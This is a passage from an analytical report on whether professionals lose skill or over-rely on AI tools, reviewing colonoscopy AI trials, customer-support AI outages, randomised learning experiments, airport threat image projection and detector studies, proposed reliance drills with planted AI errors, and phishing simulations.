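The rate on days with AI offers a clue, because those patients came from the same later period. At 25.3%, it was also below the original 28.4%. Either the doctors' own searching had deteriorated by more than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. (The 3.1-point difference could also be chance.)

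Part of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and the two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls. Among the doctors, too, the group with the higher starting rate fell more. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounted for about two-thirds of the overall fall. The fourteen men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

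Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the colon as they withdrew the camera. A doctor who hurries will find fewer adenomas even if her skill has not declined.

Another common objection is weaker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports critics' point that the numbers of adenomas and advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had really lost skill. But adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, which is the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. The drop was not significant because this measure is noisier. Advanced adenomas stayed level, at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy, but they were so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half. They also tend to be larger and easier to see, so a less attentive doctor might still find them.

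In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that the doctors had changed but dispute that this is necessarily bad. They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend more to the others, and that this is unsafe only if nobody keeps up the skills needed when the tool fails. They recommend regular periods with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for rigorous trials to find out whether the effect is real.

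Even if the drop in detection is real, the doctors may not have lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues defend their before-and-after comparison by arguing that the skills of experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. That is a good argument, but it also counts against the idea that the doctors forgot how to find adenomas. The researchers' own explanation is that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the image less when AI was marking growths. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI's marks might keep waiting when the AI is off. This would be a bad habit, and she might drop it if the AI were removed permanently.

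### Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no such fall at a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. The three-year study included 53 doctors. The researchers used statistical matching, not random assignment, to select 2,356 patients examined with AI and 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They then kept a running tally of each group of doctors' successes and failures to see whether detection improved or declined over time.

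Doctors with a detection rate of at least 25% before the AI was introduced continued to improve in the rooms without it, while those who started below 25% showed no significant change there. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a "reassuring signal", but noted that the study covered a single hospital and that developers of the AI were on the research team. The commentary also wrongly says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors. All 19 doctors in the Polish study were highly experienced.

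The result doesn't rule out harm from AI use, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Doctors may improve over three years anyway. If ordinary practice would have raised their detection rate by four points and AI use lowered it by three, the study would still have shown a gain of one point.

The matching also appears to have been imperfect. Doctors found invasive cancers in 1.8% of patients in the group without AI and 0.7% in the group with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team argue that AI is unlikely to explain this, because the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so doctors could hardly have needed help to see them. They think the two groups probably differed in ways the researchers had not measured. This casts more doubt on the comparison between rooms than on the trend within the rooms without AI, but the mix of patients in those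 rooms could also have changed over the three years.

The Polish and Japanese results can both be correct. A change of habit in the first few months would show up strongly in a three-month study but could disappear over three years. The doctors' apparent decline in the Polish study could also have come from a change of patients, and ordinary improvement could have hidden a decline in the Japanese study.

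In both studies the doctors went on using AI with other patients, so it was never taken away completely. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian study that did take it away completely, in which 13 doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori was also an author of the Polish study. The Norwegian researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

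| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors' apparent gain after the AI was removed disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each colonoscopy. Three of the seven, all with below-average rates at the start, performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so they pulled the group's average down less than before. The experienced doctors' rate fell by 1.1 points, with an interval from a fall of about five points to a rise of almost three. So the trial found no lasting harm, but it can't rule out a fall nearly as large as the one in Poland. It also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, so it may have missed a decline in finding the hardest ones to see.

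Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may wear off once the AI has gone. This fits a bad habit better than a lost skill. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may have had little to lose, because the AI had not helped them.

The trial doesn't show whether the less experienced doctors learned less than they would have without AI. They gained a good deal of practice in the roughly 17 months between their first and last phases, and the trial had no comparison group of similar doctors who trained without AI to show how much improvement to expect.

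### When the software crashes

The doctors in these studies knew when the AI was off. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) includes data on people who lost an AI tool without warning. It covers 5,172 customer-support workers who answered questions by text chat for a large software company. The tool, based on a GPT language model, suggested replies that the workers could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it to different workers at different times. On average, it helped them resolve 15% more problems an hour.

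The tool occasionally crashed for a few minutes to a few hours. One morning in September 2020, a software engineer brought the system down while testing how much load it could take, and almost every chat went without suggestions. The researchers used such outages to see whether the workers had learned anything from the AI or had only been copying it.

Workers apparently learned from using the AI tool, since during outages they finished chats about 15% to 25% faster than before they had it. They were much faster if the outage came three months after they started using the tool, but not if it came after one month. The gains appeared among workers who had followed the AI's suggestions closely from the start, and not among those who had mostly ignored them.

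An outage has some of the advantages of an unannounced withholding trial. The workers did not choose it, and they could not prepare for it or save hard problems for later. METR's developers, by contrast, held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The workers in the outage were also doing their real jobs, with customers waiting.

But an outage doesn't guarantee, as withholding AI at random does, that the cases with and without it are alike on average. Systems may be more likely to crash when they are busy, and busy hours may bring different questions. Some outages affected only people who logged in after the crash, who might differ from colleagues who had started earlier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that outages are "rare and not necessarily random". In their data, workers' gains were larger during outages than when the AI was working (10% to 15%). It would be strange if people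 worked faster without the tool than with it, so the chats were probably different. The size of the gains during outages is therefore less believable than their growth over time.

An outage also surprises workers only briefly, because they will notice within a chat or two that the suggestions have stopped. Even when the tool was working, 30% to 40% of chats had no suggestions, so these workers were used to managing without it, unlike a radiologist who sees the AI's marks on every scan.

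During an outage, the researchers could measure only how long each chat took, not whether it solved the customer's problem. A chat may have been short because the worker had learned to find the answer quickly or because the worker gave up. The outages are therefore good evidence that the AI had taught some workers to be faster, but not that it had made them better at the job.

People learned more from this tool than from the ones in the colonoscopy studies, as one might expect. A suggested reply contains both the answer and wording that a worker can remember and reuse, whereas a box on a screen shows a doctor where to look but not which features indicated an adenoma.

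### Giving earlier AI use to some people at random

When researchers compare people's unaided performance before and after they start using AI, the change they measure has two parts:

change = effect of having used AI + effect of everything else that happened in the meantime

A control group that never had the AI can separate the AI's effect from that of other changes over the same period. Suppose that four more Polish clinics had gone without AI throughout, and that their detection rate had fallen from 28.4% to 25.4% over the same months because their patients had changed. The AI would then be responsible for only 3.0 points of the 6.0-point fall at the clinics that used it. If the clinics had chosen for themselves whether to buy AI, the two groups might still have differed in other ways. Assigning the AI at random makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody has recorded.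 This requires randomising who gets to use the AI before it is taken away, whereas the Polish trial randomised only whether it was on during a given day's colonoscopies.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomised who had access to AI before everyone worked alone, in three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants solved 12 problems with fractions. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each solution, so they could get it just by typing "answer?". The AI then disappeared without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone. The second experiment repeated this with improvements, and the third used reading-comprehension questions.

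| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone after using AI | Solved by people who never had AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. To exclude people who could not do fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 with AI. The AI group therefore kept more people who were bad at fractions, which undermined the random assignment. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a test that everyone took before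 the AI appeared. The two groups then lost similar shares of people, and the gap was six points.

The second experiment also dealt with part of the disturbance problem. The control group had a sidebar too, showing solutions they had already seen, and it vanished when the AI did, so a sudden change to the screen can't explain the remaining gap. Losing something useful might still explain some of it, because few people would miss a list of old solutions. To test this, the researchers would have needed more than three test problems, enough to see whether people recovered.

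People who had used AI skipped more problems in all three experiments, though the difference in the second could be due to chance. Skipping explains only part of the gap in scores. On the problems they attempted, people who had used AI got about 71% right in the first experiment, compared with 83% for the control group. The figures were 79% and 83% in the second experiment, and 83% and 90% in the third. Skipping may matter less at work than in these experiments, because participants' pay did not depend on their answers and radiologists, for example, cannot skip patients.

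The AI group probably did worse because the control group had just practised on a dozen problems, while many people in the AI group had not. This is closer to failing to acquire a skill than to losing one, since people don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. In the second experiment, the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated. The logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same problem. People who asked an AI for help did worse once it was gone, but they may have asked because they found the puzzles hard.

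### Drafting first or copying

Liu, Guo and colleagues (*Borrowed or kept?*, 2026) avoided this problem by also assigning *how* people used the AI. They randomly divided 900 Chinese-speaking adults into three groups to write an essay on a policy question. One group had to write down a position and an outline before the software unlocked the AI, and then compare the AI's points with their own. Another was told to use the AI's text with as few changes as possible. The third had no AI. All of them wrote a second essay without AI 15 to 20 minutes after the first, and raters who did not know who was in which group scored the reasoning from 1 to 7.

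On the second essay, people who had copied from the AI scored 0.38 points lower than those who had never had it (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.59). People who had drafted first scored 0.21 points higher than the group without AI, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The safest conclusion is that drafting first prevented the harm seen with copying.

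The analysis left out 241 people, including 69 in the group without AI whose essays looked AI-written. Judging this by style is unreliable, and the researchers did so for only one group, which could have spoiled the comparison in the same way as the rule about fractions. But when they put the 69 people back, the difference was still 0.38.

As with the fractions, the copying group may have done worse because they had not warmed up, while the group without AI had just written a whole essay themselves. Liu, Guo and colleagues compared the second essay with a short one that everyone had written before any AI use. The group without AI scored about the same on both, while the copying group scored 0.49 points lower on the second. This looks more like harm from copying than a benefit from warming up, but the essays differed in length and topic, and tiredness could have cancelled out the benefit of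 practice. The researchers say the best way to settle this would be to add a group that spends the first period on an unrelated task.

They also decline to call their result deskilling, because a lower score 20 minutes later could reflect a shallow way of working that people carried over from the first essay. The result does not show what ordinary AI users lose either, since few of them are told to copy.

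Other randomised studies suggest that the way people use AI matters. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), high-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted AI later did worse alone than students who had practised without it, but a version designed to tutor them largely removed the harm. In the experiment reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), AI users who received feedback meant to make them think about their own learning scored close to the group without AI on a later unaided test. None of these studies shows how well an experienced professional works unaided after a year of using AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues cite one trial in which undergraduates performed persistently worse after AI-assisted coursework, but those students were still learning the material.

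The worry that people who use AI will never acquire a skill is greatest for doctors in training. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which combines five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, found that AI helped such doctors detect more adenomas while they were using it. It names the effect on their later work without AI as the priority for future research.

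Budzyń and colleagues propose randomised crossover trials of AI's effect on doctors' abilities. Crossovers are a poor fit for lasting changes, because a doctor who loses skill while using AI will still lack that skill in the period without it. A better design would randomly assign clinics to get AI now or a year later, since many health services already introduce new equipment in stages. Just before the second set of clinics got AI, all the doctors would work without it for several weeks. A gap between the two sets on the first day would show that a year with AI had affected unaided performance, and a gap that remained at the end would be hard to attribute to the disruption of losing AI. A gap among experienced doctors would probably reflect lost skill, whereas trainees might never have acquired it.

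## Planted threats in airport baggage screening

Airports have been planting targets in their staff's ordinary work for at least twenty years. Security officers, or screeners, search X-rays of passengers' bags for guns, knives and bombs. These hardly ever turn up, so a poor screener could work for years before anyone noticed. To find out how well screeners search, many airports use *threat image projection*. Software adds a stored X-ray of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and shows the screener the combined image. Screeners know that the software does this, but not when it will.

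A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the software planted one. If it did, the planted image disappears and she checks the bag again. Otherwise, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. A message also appears if she misses a planted image, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.

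Airports usually plant images in 1% to 4% of bags. This gives screeners practice and makes threats less rare, which should reduce the prevalence effect. The software also records every response, and airports use the hit rates for quality control. Under European Union rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a set minimum must take extra training. At many airports, they must also pass an X-ray reading test before they return to screening, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022).

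### How many images a fair score needs

A screener's hit rate depends partly on luck. The software chooses the threat and its position at random, so one person may get a run of obvious guns while a colleague gets bombs hidden behind laptops. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) studied how many images it takes for these differences to even out in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners at one international airport saw from July 2015 to June 2019.

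They treat each screener's hit rate as a true score plus an error. The true score is the hit rate she would get over an endless run of planted images, and the error is the luck of the images she happened to see. *Reliability* is the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from real differences between them:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

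If reliability is 0.7, 70% of the variation between screeners is real and 30% is luck. Buser and colleagues cite guidelines under which 0.7 is good enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. Decisions that affect individuals, such as ordering someone to retrain, call for at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

Nobody can observe true scores, so the researchers randomly split each screener's images into two halves. They then measured how closely the hit rates in the two halves agreed across all the screeners. This gives the reliability of only half the images, which is lower than the reliability of the full set. The *Spearman–Brown formula* corrects for this. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long has reliability

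r₂ = k × r₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Suppose that 100 planted images give a reliability of 0.7. With 200 images, k is 2 and the reliability is 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or 0.82. With 400 images it is 2.8 ÷ 3.1, or 0.90. An airport that has just enough images to compare groups of screeners therefore needs about four times as many to judge individuals with confidence.

The formula assumes that the extra images measure the same ability as the first ones and that this ability stays constant. Neither assumption quite holds at an airport, where each image is shown in a different bag and a screener may improve over six months. But Buser and colleagues found that the formula's predictions matched the measured reliability well for different numbers of images.

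They then calculated how many images each screener would need to see in a half-year.

| Reliability | Images needed, first half-year | Screeners who saw fewer | Images needed, eighth half-year | Screeners who saw fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 16% | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 25% | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 52% | 728 | 100% |

By the end of the study, half a year of data would not have been enough for the airport to judge any screener to the highest standard. The airport could have waited longer or planted more images, but waiting would have left a weak screener at work longer.

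### Why better scores made the test worse

The number of images needed had doubled because the screeners' scores had bunched near the top. Their average hit rate rose during the study and was below 90% only for the first two and a half years. In an invented example of why this matters, two airports each plant 100 images per screener, and the true hit rates at the second airport are higher and closer together.

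| | First airport | Second airport |
|---|---|---|
| Average hit rate | 80% | 93% |
| Typical real difference from the average (standard deviation) | 8 points | 3 points |
| Typical error from luck (standard deviation) | 4 points | 2.6 points |
| Reliability | 64 ÷ (64 + 16) = 0.80 | 9 ÷ (9 + 6.5) = 0.58 |

Chance affects scores less at the second airport because screeners there catch nearly everything. But the real differences between screeners are smaller too, and have shrunk much more than the chance errors in their scores, so the scores rank screeners less reliably. Buser and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data.

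Scores can be precise and still have low reliability. The second airport measures each screener's hit rate more accurately than the first does, with a typical error of 2.6 points instead of 4. Its scores are good enough to check whether someone is above a minimum of, say, 70%, but it would have trouble using them to pick the best tenth of its staff for a bonus.

The reason the scores rose is less clear. The screeners may have improved through experience or training, or the airport may have hired better people. Screeners may also have learned to recognise the planted images. The airport had two types of X-ray machine, each with a library of about 1,000 images, and replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Screeners saw an average of 345 planted images per half-year. At that rate, someone who stayed all four years would have seen about 2,800, many of which must have been repeats, though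 on different bags. Buser and colleagues could not separate familiarity with the images from skill. An airport could try to do so by comparing hit rates on new images with those on equally difficult old ones.

The researchers recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. This should make the scores more reliable, but it would also lower them even if no screener had become worse. To compare scores between years, the airport would need to keep some images unchanged, and screeners are most likely to learn those images.

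### Comparing the scores with real weapons

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at noticing pasted-in pictures. Airports can check for this with *covert tests*, in which someone posing as a passenger tries to get a physical object, such as a knife or an imitation bomb, through the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared the results of about 1,180 covert tests with the same screeners' hit rates on planted images in the six months before and after each test.

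Screeners who scored better on planted images also did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher went with about 1.5 times the odds of catching the real object. Screeners caught 79% of the objects on average, so this corresponds to roughly 85% for someone one standard deviation above the average score and 72% for someone one standard deviation below. An airport can therefore use scores on planted images to help predict who would catch a real weapon. It could hardly do this with covert tests alone, because the average screener in the analysis had only two or three of them in four years.

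Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a moderate correlation of 0.31 between planted-image scores and covert-test results in one dataset and no correlation in another. Their own study is more convincing because it is large and adjusts for object type and test difficulty. However, the airport's staff reviewed the difficulty of each test after they knew the result, so they may have been inclined to call a test hard because someone had failed it.

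Part of the link may also come from screeners' readiness to call a bag suspicious, rather than from their skill. Buser (2023) explains in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that a hit rate depends on this readiness as well as on how well a screener can see what is in a bag. Someone who stops more bags will catch more planted images and more real weapons, but will also raise more false alarms. The airport's software did not record false alarms in a form that would let the researchers check for this effect.

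Screeners also had a lower hit rate in covert tests than on planted images. Buser and colleagues warn that an airport should not expect a screener who catches 90% of planted images to catch 90% of real threats. Scores on planted images are better for comparing screeners, or for following the same group over time, than for predicting how many weapons would get through.

### Planted images that look fake

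One reason for the gap could be that some planted images are too easy to spot. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 of the airport's planted images. About 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely situation. In some, the threat seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lay at an odd angle to everything around it. In others, the picture looked fine but the threat was somewhere an attacker would be unlikely to put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images with a threat added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a threat added to a bag.

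If screeners spot these flaws instead of the weapons, their scores will be too high. They might also get into the habit of looking for flaws that no real bomb would have. To test how much the flaws matter, the same research team had 83 other screeners search the same images in a simulated task (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*). Threats that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find, perhaps because a screener has to see the threat before noticing the problem. Threats at odd angles were easier to find, but only about one image in six had one. The researchers estimate that without them, the airport's screeners would have missed 12.8% of planted images instead of 11.7%.

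Easy bags made a bigger difference. The hit rate was about 10 percentage points lower when the researchers left out images with the threat in an uncluttered bag or tray. A real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag, so this could explain much of the gap between planted images and covert tests. Airports could reduce the problem by programming the software to choose fuller bags more often. The estimates for easy bags and odd angles both come from comparing images that differed in many ways, so they are less certain than results from an experiment that changed one feature at a time.

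Planted images may also lead screeners to expect that threats are never real. A screener who has seen bombs only in planted images may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it has planted nothing there. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, staff still had to examine such a bag further, but they might do so half-heartedly. The researchers give this as one reason to keep running covert tests, which remind screeners that a real object may be in the bag.

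### When a machine also looks for bombs

The X-ray machines in the four-year study had no automated explosive detection, so although the planted images were trap trials, the screeners had no advice to follow or resist. Their hit rates measured how well they could find threats by themselves, not whether they would still look carefully after a machine had found nothing. The students in Skitka's study show how much performance can differ between those two situations.

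Many airports now have machines that draw a red frame around anything that might be explosive. Both the frames and their absence serve as advice to screeners. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested what happens when such a detector misses a bomb. They randomly divided 100 professional screeners into three groups and analysed the results of 98. One group saw electronic devices in trays without a detector, another saw devices in trays with the detector's frames, and the third also had the frames but saw the devices inside bags, where threats are harder to find. Each person looked at 384 images, of which 16 contained a bomb built into a laptop or another device. The researchers simulated the detector by placing the frames themselves, and they marked 12 of the 16 bombs.

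The last two rows of this table are calculated from the published figures. The final row assumes that a hand search would always find the bomb.

| | Devices in trays | Devices inside bags |
|---|---|---|
| Caught when the detector marked the bomb | 58% | 46% |
| Caught when the detector missed the bomb | 40% | 18% |
| Caught overall | 54% | 39% |
| Caught overall if staff searched every marked item | 85% | 80% |

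These figures do not establish Huegli and colleagues' conclusion that screeners missed most of the unmarked bombs because they relied too much on the detector, though it may be true. When devices were in trays, screeners with a detector found 54% of the bombs overall and screeners without one found fewer, so the unaided screeners missed about half or more. If they would also have missed 60% of the four unmarked bombs, the detector's failure to mark them did no harm. To find out, the researchers would have to compare both groups on the same four bombs. The experiment had no unaided group for devices inside bags, so screeners may have missed 82% of the unmarked bombs there only because those bombs were hard to see.

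The evidence for under-reliance is stronger. Of the 12 bombs that the detector marked, screeners let through an average of about five in the trays and more than six in the bags, about twice as many as they missed among the four unmarked bombs. Both groups did worse than the detector would have done alone, since it found 75% of the bombs.

The screeners had some reason to ignore the frames. The detector marked 12 of the bombs (75%), but it also marked 34 of the 48 harmless devices included for comparison (71%), so a frame around a laptop was almost no evidence of whether the laptop was dangerous. Screeners had a similar reason to distrust the detector in an earlier experiment by the same team, reported in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*. When only about three in ten of its alarms were correct, they ignored about half of the correct alarms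 on difficult targets.

Huegli and colleagues recommend that staff search every bag the detector marks, without letting the screener overrule the alarm. In their experiment, that would have meant searching 46 of the 384 items. This would prevent screeners from dismissing correct alarms, but they would still have to find the bombs the detector missed.

### Missed bombs and misplaced frames

Screeners sometimes catch what the detector misses. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 screeners with a detector that marked 48 of 64 bombs. After some participants were excluded, each group caught between 90% and 93% of the bombs. To reach 90%, screeners must have caught at least 60% of the unmarked bombs, even if they caught every marked one. The bombs were not built into electronic devices, so trained screeners could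 more easily recognise the wires and detonators. An operator's ability to catch a detector's mistakes evidently depends a good deal on how hard the target is to see, as well as on how much she trusts the machine. This experiment had no unaided group either, so it can't show whether the detector made screeners less careful about unmarked bombs.

The study gives better evidence about another kind of wrong advice, in which the detector puts a frame around a harmless object while a knife lies elsewhere in the bag. The researchers randomly assigned screeners to three groups. The detector's false frames were all on bags without a threat for one group, all on bags that contained a gun or a knife for another, and a mix of the two for the third. All three groups looked for knives, but screeners whose detectors put frames in the wrong part of the image found a smaller share of them, by about eight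 percentage points.

The detector looked only for explosives, so it gave no advice about knives. The frame may have drawn screeners' attention to the wrong place, or they may have stopped searching after dealing with it. An airport that tested only whether its staff caught unmarked bombs would miss this problem. The eight points may understate the effect of a misplaced frame, because even in the group with the most misplaced frames, only half of the bags with knives had one.

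Threats were far more common in these simulations than at a checkpoint, and nearly all of the evidence comes from one group of Swiss researchers and their collaborators. New scanners that produce three-dimensional images should also give fewer false alarms. But airports already have most of what they need to measure reliance in live work. The software could plant an image of a bomb without the detector's frame in some bags, and the same image in similar bags with the detector switched off. If screeners caught fewer of the bombs when the detector was on but missed them than when it was off, the difference would be the harm done by relying on it.

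Switching off the detector for real passengers' bags would make flights less safe. But screeners of bags that go into the hold work from images and never see the bags, so airports can show them a complete stored image of a bag with a bomb already inside. Airports could hide the detector's advice on that image without leaving any real bag unprotected.

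## Hidden error drills for staff who use AI

Airports can test screeners with images of weapons because the software that displays a bag can also alter the picture. Employers can test staff who use AI assistants in a similar way. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose *reliance drills*, which are trap trials that an organisation runs on its own staff. The organisation would secretly make an assistant's output worse from time to time and check whether staff reject it.

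The main example is a clinic where an AI drafts doctors' replies to patients' emails. A doctor can edit the draft or send it as it is, and a busy doctor may be tempted to send it without reading it properly.

### From planted error to debriefing

The clinic first chooses an error that is serious enough to matter but not too obvious. Hunter and colleagues reason that doctors usually give patients reliable information, so any mistake that could harm a patient makes the draft worse than what the doctor would have written. For example, if a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner, the clinic might plant a draft telling her that she can, although the combination can cause dangerous bleeding. The choice is harder in jobs where a quick, rough answer may be better than a slow, accurate one. Hunter and colleagues suggest that managers in such jobs plant mistakes of varying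 severity and decide whether they can accept the ones that staff miss.

A tester can write the error by hand or instruct the AI to make one. Instructing the AI takes less work, but somebody should still check the result, because the AI might make a more dangerous mistake than the tester wanted, or none at all.

The next step is to assess the risks. An unannounced drill during normal work gives the most realistic result, but it is safe only if the tester can stop it before anyone gets hurt. Hunter and colleagues advise more caution when staff are under time pressure or their decisions are irreversible. They consider the email drill fairly safe because most patients' questions are not urgent and the software can stop the doctor from sending anything during a drill. Doctors could also suspend drills when a patient needs an immediate answer.

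The clinic then runs the drill, perhaps on one email in a thousand. If a doctor tries to send the planted error, the clinic flags her as possibly over-reliant on the AI. Afterwards it checks that nobody has acted on the false information, and it debriefs the doctor so she doesn't conclude the AI is useless. It also watches for damage to morale and staff who switch to chatbots that the clinic doesn't monitor.

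The clinic starts gently, by telling the doctor what she missed. If she keeps failing, she might take a course on techniques such as checklists. If many doctors fail, the clinic should review its own procedures, and in an extreme case it could stop using the AI.

One problem with this plan is that doctors may not use most of the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used AI drafts only 19.4% of the time. If the clinic's doctors were similar, about four in five planted drafts would go unused and so test nobody. Counting those drafts as passes would make the doctors look much more vigilant than they are.

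Doctors can edit an AI draft without checking it for errors, since an edit may only shorten the text or soften its tone. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit AI drafts before sending them. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors answered 18 patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error. A clinic should therefore count how many errors remain in the final messages, not how many drafts the doctors changed.

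### Why a failed drill does not prove over-reliance

Hunter and colleagues also count a person as over-reliant only if she would have done better alone. But their drill doesn't measure how she would have done alone. They assume she would have done better, because doctors are generally reliable.

The assumption is safer for some errors than for others. A doctor writing her own reply would rarely tell a patient on blood thinners to take ibuprofen. But if a draft to a patient with back pain deliberately omits a question about numbness in the legs, many doctors in a hurry might have left it out of their own replies too. The figures below are invented and assume that 100 doctors receive each draft.

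| Planted error | Doctors who send it | Doctors who make the same mistake without a draft | Extra mistakes caused by the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says an unsafe drug is safe | 60 | 5 | 55 |
| Leaves out an important question | 60 | 50 | 10 |

The clinic would flag 60 doctors in each case. In the first case most of them need to read drafts more carefully, while in the second most of them need to learn what to ask patients with back pain.

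Withholding trials would show how often doctors make the same mistake without an AI draft. The clinic could hide the draft for some messages of the same kind and have another doctor check the replies for that mistake. As with the mammograms, the totals would still not show which of the 60 were over-reliant.

Trials that withhold the AI would also show how long a reply takes without it. Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors, and the university's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing AI drafts may take doctors longer than writing replies themselves. A doctor who carefully checks every draft would pass every drill but might get through her inbox faster without the AI.

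Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that drills measure only a small part of over-reliance, namely whether people can spot mistakes in the AI's output. They also propose an experiment that would include the missing comparison. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 hard multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work alone, another with AI, and a third with the same AI plus one or two drills with feedback. The researchers would measure over-reliance by counting the questions that more students got right alone than with AI.

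That count could mislead, because chance alone would put the unaided group ahead on nearly half the questions even if the AI made no difference. It would be better to compare the groups' average scores on questions where the AI was wrong. If the students who faced drills did worse overall than those who simply had the AI, the drills probably backfired by making them too suspicious of it.

### What fake phishing emails have taught employers

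No organisation appears to have published the results of a drill that hid wrong AI advice in its staff's live work. Fortune (2024) describes one of the closest published efforts, a field experiment by Accenture and MIT. It gave 140 Accenture research staff a tool that put "speedbumps" into AI-generated text to make them think harder about possible errors. The tool was meant to help staff notice mistakes, not to test them secretly.

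Hunter and colleagues model their proposal on *phishing simulations*, in which an employer sends its staff fake scam emails to see who falls for them. These have a much longer record. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, a 2025 paper by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a trial at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. The system sent 19,789 employees a fake email in each of eight months in 2023. An employee failed by clicking on the link.

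The hospital randomly divided the employees into five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw a training page. The page was either fixed text or an interactive exercise, and either generic or about the email they had just received. In the fifth group, anyone who clicked saw an ordinary error message. After the first month, the trained groups' failure rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. Their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 13.7%), so training probably helped a little.

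The wording of the email mattered much more. These are four of the ten fake emails:

| Subject of the email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, range across the four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

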